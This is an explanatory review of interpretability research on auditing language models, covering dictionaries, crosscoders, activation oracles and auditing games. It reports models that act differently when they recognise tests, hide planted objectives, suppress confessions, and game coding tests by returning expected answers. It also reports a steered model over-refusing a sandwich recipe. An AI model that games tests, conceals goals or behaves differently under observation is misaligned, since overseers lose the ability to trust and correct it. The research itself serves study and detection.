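Researchers had hoped that dictionary features would have other advantages to make up for this loss. A classifier that uses a few understandable features might keep working on unfamiliar text, because it would be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in its training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, made this prediction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that it was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

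Dictionaries also failed to outperform a simpler method of steering. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues report that dictionary features did no better, despite years of hope that they would provide cleaner directions.

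There is also evidence in favour of dictionary features, which in one case helped researchers both explain and change a model's behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Using a dictionary, they traced the drop to attention, which no longer focused on the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

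Steering results also depend on which feature the researcher chooses. In Tan and colleagues' test of AI agents, features chosen by experts steered the model far better than those chosen by the best agent, although both came from the same dictionary. Dorrell cites Arad and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that dictionary features can control a model's output. A poor result with one feature is therefore not strong evidence against the whole dictionary.

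Nanda and colleagues, too, still recommend dictionaries for finding things that nobody thought to look for. They mention three successes: features that indicate whether a model knows about a person or thing, the discovery of a hidden goal, and evidence that a model was planning ahead. When researchers already know what they want to study, they are better off collecting labelled examples of it. An auditor checking for a known problem should therefore start with a probe, which is cheaper and usually more accurate.

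### Different runs find different features

A feature found by open-ended search is more convincing if a second search finds it too. But dictionaries trained on the same activations with the same settings can differ substantially if their random starting points differ, a finding that Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, credit to Paulo and Belrose (2025). Some features may therefore come from the training procedure and not from the model.

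Choi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which has to compute the feature values in one step. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search that repeatedly adjusts the feature values for each activation to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

If an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a simple encoder gives the directions the values 3, 4 and 5. Multiplied by these values, the directions add up to twice the activation. With a penalty of 1, ConSDL's search would select only the third direction, with a value of 4. The penalty makes this value too small, so a second step recalculates it without the penalty and gets 5, which reconstructs the activation exactly. The method updates the directions only after this step. It also penalises features that are active together and point in nearly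 the same direction, because otherwise the dictionary fills up with duplicates.

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. They paired learned directions with true ones and measured the average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary TopK dictionary scored 0.98 with 3,072 true features but only 0.18 with 12,288. ConSDL scored close to 1 in all 16 versions of the test, including those in which some features were much rarer than others.

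Across these tests, methods that gave similar results in separate runs also tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions. Agreement between runs is therefore some evidence that a feature is real, but not proof, because the same mistake could occur in every run.

ConSDL's improvement was smaller on real models, tested on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and two vision models. The average similarity between the directions from separate runs was 0.84, 18 per cent higher than the average for six existing methods but only 2 per cent higher than the best of them. The consistency of feature values improved more, by 13 per cent over the best existing method. ConSDL did not improve sparse probing. With five features on Pythia-160M, it scored 0.78, while TopK scored 0.80.

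The consistency score can also be misleading by itself. When the researchers removed the penalty on duplicates, the score on Pythia rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the dictionary's 12,288 features were now duplicates.

ConSDL costs more to train than an ordinary dictionary, and its creators have not shown that it works on models with billions of parameters. For now, an auditor of a large model could train several ordinary dictionaries and give more weight to the features that recur. Five narrow dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B cost only about a dollar. A feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

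Another useful control is to train a dictionary on a copy of the model whose weights are random. An untrained network hasn't learned any concepts, so a convincing label for one of its features must come from patterns in the text or from the labelling method. If the labels for the trained model score no higher, the scores are not evidence that the dictionary has found something the model learned.

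### What the laboratories use on their own models

Anthropic still uses dictionaries on recent models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, it examined Claude Mythos Preview with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and researchers used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour. An outsider with public weights could follow the same procedure. But Anthropic trained its dictionary on a snapshot from late in the model's training, and developers of open-weight models usually keep such snapshots private.

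A newer tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Training doesn't directly require the description to be true or readable, although the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

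Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. They published their training code and ready-made versions for popular open-weight models, so outsiders can use the method too. Training a new version is much harder than training a sparse autoencoder because it involves two more models that start out as large as the original.

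The Jacobian lens is much simpler. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each input number affects each output number. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get one matrix per layer, which they use to read out the concepts the model represents there. Some tokens give very noisy tables that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, calculate a separate matrix for each group, and combine the matrices with weights that mostly exclude the noisy groups. In their tests, this lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They released the code and the finished matrices, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

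Some researchers think dictionaries may be unnecessary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's own neurons are easier to understand than most of the field has assumed. They report that each neuron matters on relatively few inputs, can be described briefly, and behaves predictably. One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. If this holds up, it would help outsiders considerably, because neurons come with the weights, need no extra training, and are identical in every copy of the model. It would also undermine a main reason for training dictionaries, the belief that single neurons are too confusing to read.

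Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, which has made some of the few public dictionaries for very large open-weight models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If Goodfire began working mainly for one laboratory, outsiders could lose an important source of these dictionaries.

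The laboratories are not far ahead of the methods they have published. Their larger advantage is access to their own models. OpenAI, for example, released a viewer for the features in its GPT-4 dictionary, but outsiders can't run GPT-4 to test what those features do.

### How the laboratories have changed their priorities

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead work on specific safety problems, judging its methods by measurable results. The team regretted spending so long reducing the reconstruction error of dictionaries, because nobody could say how low the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. It now recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before anything more complicated, and notes that simple methods need less compute, which suits researchers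 outside the large companies.

One reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so choosing research for its foreseeable benefits may prevent the most important advances. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Google still makes dictionaries, and released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set, the same month.

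Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include white-box monitoring (checking a model's activations for signs of trouble) and investigating why models have misbehaved, including in recent cyberattacks on real people and systems.

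Lindsey gives several reasons for the change, including a growing concern that a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If open-weight models develop in the same way, outsiders will also have to rely more on activations.

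Outsiders can already monitor the activations of any open-weight model they run themselves. But better public dictionaries would not let them monitor a model during training or while customers are using it, or examine the records after something goes wrong, as a laboratory can.

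## What have outsiders found inside open-weight models?

Researchers have used dictionaries to study censorship, copyright refusals, political bias and tool use in models they did not build. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from rival developers, looking for features that one model has and another lacks.

### One dictionary for two models

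In model diffing, an inspector compares a new model with a familiar one and studies the differences, without having to guess beforehand what they will be. Similarly, programmers reviewing a new version of software usually read only the lines that changed.

Separately trained models learn different directions, so an inspector cannot compare their activations number by number. A crosscoder instead learns one list of features for both models. Each feature has one value at each token and two directions, one per model. A separate encoder processes each model's activation, and the crosscoder averages the two results and keeps the largest values. Two decoders then rebuild both activations from these shared feature values.

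If feature i has direction dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B, the lengths of the two directions show which model uses it more:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Lengths of 4 and 1 give 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to A. A value of 0.5 means both models use it equally.

Training pushes features towards 0.5, the value for a feature shared equally by both models. Suppose there is room for one more feature, and adding a concept lowers the error by 1 for each model that represents that concept. A concept found in both models lowers the total error by 2 and a concept found in only one lowers it by 1, so training favors the shared concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also concludes that the standard method overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially.

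Jiralerspong and Bricken's variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features for each model. In the main version, 5 per cent of the 131,072 features (about 6,550) belong to A, 5 per cent belong to B, and the rest are shared. The loss is

L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + 0.03 · L_aux

Here x_A and x_B are the two activations. Their reconstructions, x̂_A and x̂_B, each use only the shared features and those reserved for that model. L_aux is the usual extra term for reviving dead features. A feature reserved for A cannot reduce B's error, so shared concepts have no advantage over model-specific ones in that part of the dictionary.

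The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. For each comparison they used 100 million pairs of activations from the middle of the networks, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations.

The two models split text into tokens differently, which makes their activations harder to pair. One might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The software extended the shorter piece of text until both pieces matched, then paired the activations at the last token of each. This worked on more than 99 per cent of 1,000 test texts.

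Collecting the activations took about 72 H100-hours per comparison, and training about 24 more. Together, these would cost about $380 at the November median price. Each experiment also needed about 500,000 requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, mainly to label features. Even at one cent each, the requests would add $5,000.

### Censorship, patriotism and copyright

Among the features reserved for Qwen, the researchers found one they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something close to propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending to poor countries. The DeepSeek model had a similar general feature, but this is only weak confirmation because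 that model is built on Qwen.

Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. When asked to describe Italy with this feature strengthened, Llama praised the United States as a global superpower.

In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics and book passages it would otherwise have refused to write, though it mostly made up the words. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The feature therefore affects whether the model tries to reproduce a text, not whether it can recall it.

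Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research, but they did not know about the copyright behaviour, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. Even so, anyone who had asked GPT-OSS for a song lyric would have seen it refuse, and the comparison only gave researchers a reason to ask. Language models can also look for such differences by reading two models' replies, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found this about as effective as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

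### What the steering tests establish

To measure each main feature's effect, the researchers steered the models on sets of 30 prompts and had Claude rate the replies. They changed the activation at every token by

x′ = x + α · s_max · d

where d is the feature's direction and s_max is the highest value the feature reached on the training text. With α = 1, steering adds the feature at its natural maximum. The political features had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other.

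These results show that the directions can change behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the features produce the same behaviour in normal use, because some pushes were far outside the natural range. The description of Italy used α = 5, and a similar one of India used α = 10. The copyright feature is more convincing because it had an effect at α = 0.8, when GPT-OSS's written reasoning began to include the question of whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted.

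Suppressing a feature by subtraction also differs from switching it off. Suppose the feature's natural maximum is 10, and its value is 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Switching it off would leave 0 on both. Steering with α = −1 subtracts 10 from both, which moves the activations to −8 and −10 along that direction and disturbs even the token where the feature was inactive. Setting the feature to zero would better test whether the model's usual refusal depends on it.

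Steering cannot show where a behaviour came from either. Qwen's developers may have trained the model to avoid these subjects, or it may have learned to do so from its training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say which.

### How many features they searched

The findings came from a very large search, shown below for the four models. A label passed if Claude could use it to tell the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly from ten random ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Claude then flagged features whose labels suggested harmful or otherwise concerning behaviour.

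| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek distillation | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved features (approximate) | 6,550 | 6,550 | 6,550 | 6,550 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Label passed | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Main findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The eight main findings include a feature that makes GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, though only at strengths that also make its replies less coherent. Claude flagged 1,063 features in all, mostly for subjects such as violence, sex and hacking, but many are probably false alarms. Llama and Qwen each had reserved features for hacking and for attempts to bypass safety rules, yet both models refuse such requests in similar ways. The design may encourage this mismatch, because training fills about 6,550 places per model even if the two models differ in fewer ways.

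The labels can also mislead. The automatic label for the "CCP alignment" feature described Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution. It names the subject of the texts but omits that the feature makes Qwen defend the government. The labels were tested only on the strongest activations, so a label could pass and still be wrong about weaker ones.

The researchers also tested whether each feature was exclusive to one model. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer the feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The political features all scored the maximum of 5, but so did a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for Django, a tool for building websites. Both models can presumably discuss both subjects. A high score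 means only that the map failed to transfer the effect, and the researchers caution that a feature can be exclusive to one model even if the concept it represents is not.

Nobody knows the true false-positive rate for real models, so the researchers compared designs on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each of two imaginary models. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two earlier designs, but usually with a higher false-positive rate. They accept this for safety work because later tests can rule out false alarms but can't recover features that the search missed. But an auditor needs the resources to run those tests.

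The advantage over ordinary crosscoders is also less certain on real models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used both kinds of crosscoder to improve one model's tool use and measured how much the change affected a second model. The side effect averaged 6.1 percentage points over 36 runs with reserved features and 8.9 points over 12 runs without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

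Jiralerspong and Bricken did not work for the developers of the models they inspected, but Bricken works at Anthropic, a competitor of those developers, and Jiralerspong held an Anthropic fellowship. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to label the features, choose which to examine and grade the steering, and they checked 25 of its similarity ratings by hand. They published their training code, so a group with no commercial interest could repeat the work with a different judge. Anthropic says the method is no "silver bullet" because one comparison can turn up thousands of features.

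### Steering DeepSeek R1

Goodfire's dictionaries for the full DeepSeek R1 show that outsiders can inspect a far larger model. The dictionaries include features for parts of the reasoning process, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. Strengthening a division feature while R1 worked out 1024 times 2 made the model treat the problem as division. Strengthening another feature, labelled "Answer Quickly", shortened its reasoning about the meaning of life.

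With some features, stronger steering made R1 return to its original behaviour. Other models usually fixate on the feature's subject and then become incoherent. R1 also became incoherent, but only after it had returned to its original behaviour. Goodfire suggests that R1 may detect its own confusion and correct itself, a tendency that its training in long reasoning could have encouraged.

Goodfire had not studied how often this happens or tested that explanation, and it presented only a handful of features. Its work explored R1 but did not audit the model's safety. The practical lesson for auditors is to try a feature at several strengths.

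### Partisan signals behind neutral answers

Political scientists have reported that language models lean left, based mostly on the models' answers to questionnaires. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) instead looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the base model with the chat version that Meta trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

An earlier study trained a probe on the chat version's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. The probe's direction gives any text a score, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. Tam calculated this score for 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", in both versions of the model.

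The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the chat version's from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model continued the Medicare sentence with "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat version described the policy neutrally.

Tam then trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on the tweets' activations, ranked the features by how well they separated the parties, and read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top-ranked features. Five features had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on Joe Biden, and all 30 of its top tweets were Republican. On the 84 sentences, these five features activated occasionally in the base model and never in the chat version.

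Tam concludes that Meta's training disconnected the partisan signal from the model's writing without removing it, so something else, such as learning a user's politics, might reconnect it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), a companion study, offers some support, as it found that pushing the chat version along the partisan direction made its text more partisan, though occasionally in favour of the opposite party to the one intended. The model's normal answers looked balanced, so reading them alone would not have revealed the signal.

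Tam warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all, because the probe was trained on the chat version. Tam also used one dictionary for both versions, so part of the difference between them could come from the dictionary fitting one of them poorly.

The chat version's scores also averaged 0.17, on the Republican side, although its answers were neutral. An auditor who relied on the score alone would have reported a bias that did not appear in the model's writing. Tam points out that questionnaires can also mislead, because they force a model to agree or disagree when it would otherwise have given both sides.

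### A bank's monitor and a government test

A bank that uses an open-weight model is also an outsider, and it answers to customers and regulators. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a monitor they built at Barclays for AI agents, models that act through external tools such as databases or payment systems. Before each action, the monitor estimates whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next tool call would be.

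Tatsat and Shater's monitor uses public dictionaries for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, including Google's Gemma Scope. It averages the activations over the last 32 tokens, converts them to features, and passes selected features to two probes. On test data, the first probe was right about whether a tool was needed 75.3 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma, compared with about half the time for guessing. In a separate test, GPT-OSS failed to call a needed tool in 343 cases, and the probe caught about 258 of them.

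The risk probe's accuracy for GPT-OSS was 90.3 per cent, which makes it look better than it is. Always answering "low" would have scored 88.8 per cent, because 876 of the 987 actions were low-risk. More usefully, the probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

Probes trained directly on the activations were more accurate than those using dictionary features. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the dictionary features because a bank can examine what triggered a warning. For Gemma's risk probe, the leading features concerned passwords and logging in, which are sensible signs of risk. For the tool probe, many of the feature labels were as vague as "numbers and numerical data", which would not help an investigator much.

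Tatsat and Shater also set leading features to zero to see whether the monitor relied on them. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the first probe's decision in four of ten cases. This explains the monitor's decisions, but it doesn't show whether those features cause the agent to use a tool. The reported tests used stored data, not a system running in the bank.

Banking rules do not yet specify what such a monitor should prove. Rules for "model risk management" usually require banks to check the models they rely on. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI and AI agents from those rules.

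The British and American governments' assessment of Kimi K3 covered the model's behaviour but not its internals. Official testers with the weights could also check whether the model internally represents that it is being tested, or whether changing its internals improves its performance.

### Evidence that others can check

Regulators, banks and courts would mostly read inspection reports rather than repeat the inspections themselves. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether evidence from a model's internals makes such reports more reliable. Yoo had Qwen 2.5 7B act as the auditor and write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, explaining who had to do what under each one.

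Yoo kept the passage and instructions the same while varying the supporting evidence in ten ways, for a total of 600 reports. "Surface" evidence was quotations from the passage and notes on them. Internal evidence came from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage, and included dictionary features and steering results. Each item came with its source and a caveat. Reviewers scored some of the reports from 1 to 5 against their own reading of the passages. Higher scores are better except on misuse, which measures how much a report relies on irrelevant evidence or reads too much into the evidence.

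| Evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports worse. Adding it to surface evidence made the reports slightly more useful, but also increased misuse in all 60 cases. The combined evidence contained about 23 items, compared with about three in the surface evidence, so the improvement may have come from having more material.

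Yoo also gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong passage. The auditor still cited an average of 9.65 items per report, compared with 10.13 from all sources when the evidence was genuine. In 39 of the 60 reports, the conclusions were largely correct but the misuse score was 4 or 5. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader could easily have taken the citations as proof of conclusions the auditor had drawn from the passage itself.

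These were small models interpreting policy documents, and a human expert examining a dangerous model might be more careful. But the same test would be easy to apply to a model audit. A reviewer could replace some of the feature evidence with evidence from an unrelated model and see whether the auditor's conclusions changed.

In Yoo's format, researchers should cite specific evidence for each finding and state its uncertainty. An entry for the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B could give the exact model version, the layer (12), the feature's number (45837), and the texts that activate it. It would list every steering strength tried, including those that failed, and the result of the same test on the DeepSeek model. It would also state that Claude flagged 276 GPT-OSS features and that the researchers presented two as main findings. Its caveats would be that suppressing the feature made replies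 less coherent and that the "copyrighted" text was mostly invented. Another group with the public weights and the crosscoder could then check the finding without asking OpenAI or the original researchers.

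## Do dictionaries help auditors find hidden behaviour?

The inspections described so far had no list of known behaviours to check the findings against. When Jiralerspong and Bricken presented eight main findings from four models, nobody could say how many important behaviours they had missed. To measure whether a tool helps auditors, researchers need a model with a hidden behaviour that somebody already knows about. In an auditing game, one group trains such a behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

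Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a model's replies during training. The fictional study listed 52 faults in these networks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Claude to exploit 47 of the faults and hide this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective, and SAEs were among the tools they used.

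A human team can play the game only once, because it then knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) used AI agents instead, with less encouraging results for dictionaries. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The successful SAE may have mainly been a complicated way to search the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

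### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A tool might suit only one target model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models for *AuditBench*. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

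The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, but a model with something to hide might not. The researchers therefore used automated prompts to collect confessions, then rewrote the replies to remove the confessions. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the rewritten replies, along with conversations that displayed the hidden behaviour so that the models would keep it. They trained others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models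 confessed less. Two ways of planting a behaviour and two of suppressing confessions give four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set a system prompt, and in most trials it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, where nine false accusations would badly damage the auditor's credibility.

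### Prompts beat internal tools

The three most successful tools used only prompts:

- Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without presenting it as a conversation.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's reply, such as "My hidden goal is", and lets the target continue.

Each came in two versions. In the simple version, the agent wrote its own prompts. In the assisted version, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

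| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three, simple versions | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A commercial chat service may not allow these techniques, but anyone running downloaded weights controls the entire input. Public weights are therefore useful even to auditors who don't examine the model's activations.

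Five tools used the target model's internals. The SAE tool listed features from Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, and the logit lens translated a middle layer's activations into likely next words. Activation oracles described activations in sentences. The other two steered the model, one towards honest answers and one towards the internal state that confession-seeking prefills produce. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any of the four groups of models.

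On average, the internal tools helped with only one group of models, those trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess. The success rate for this group rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with the internal tools. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering, the strongest internal tools overall, probably account for most of the gain. But assisted text completion reached 86.6 per cent on the same models.

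For models trained on transcripts and given SFT, the internal tools made almost no difference. For the two KTO groups, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four points. The models trained on transcripts and given KTO were the hardest to audit by any method. No tool beat chat alone on these models by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

### Why agents miss good evidence

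Tools that produced good evidence often failed to make the agent more successful, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the evidence separately by showing a language model each tool's output along with the true behaviour and asking whether the output pointed towards it. The agent, unlike this model, had to work out the behaviour for itself.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never used it. In other runs, the tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

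Even an agent that reads the evidence may not understand what it means. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. A feature's label usually names a subject, and the auditor still has to guess what the model does wrong with it.

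With the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent did make the connection. Using chat alone, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents with SFT. With the SAE tool, it succeeded in 8. It saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. It succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and text completion.

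### Tools that describe activations in sentences

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training in answering questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt containing a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, they take its own activation h at the placeholder and add the target's activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

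h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shortens it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle read activations from different layers even though their lengths vary widely.

An SAE can learn from activations alone, but an oracle also needs questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples, made up of questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the activations. The prediction exercises require no labelling. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B, or about $39 and $415 at the November median prices. Outsiders can afford this, and the researchers have also published their trained oracles.

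One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal tool. In another test, it identified hidden instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier internal tool. It matched or beat the best prompting method in two of three such tests of secret-keeping.

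Oracles often give wrong answers, and they answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests ways of attaching a confidence estimate to each answer, which an auditor would need. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, so if an oracle doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which adds nothing for an auditor who can read the text.

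A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being given a question. It uses two copies of the target model, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. Training does not require correct descriptions to compare against, but untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on Claude's guesses about what a model would be processing at a given point in a text.

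Those initial guesses can have a lasting effect. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on Qwen2.5-7B in which an NLA started from entirely implausible statements. The NLA reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as usual, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible, so an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is true.

NLAs are also much more expensive than SAEs. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, which would cost about $2,300. Describing one activation takes about 500 output tokens, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The descriptions often contain invented details, although their general themes are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens.

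One study tested NLAs and SAEs on the Claude model from the original auditing game, after training both tools on generic text without the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could discover that the model was exploiting known reward-model faults, even without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the broader idea of exploiting reward models.

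The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. An outsider could start from the same copy if the weights were public. But the output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, instead of near the middle, did not mention reward models, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could miss the main finding.

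### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that models had acquired in ordinary training. Their method, CHIVE, collects 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, most of them written by real users. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

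In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

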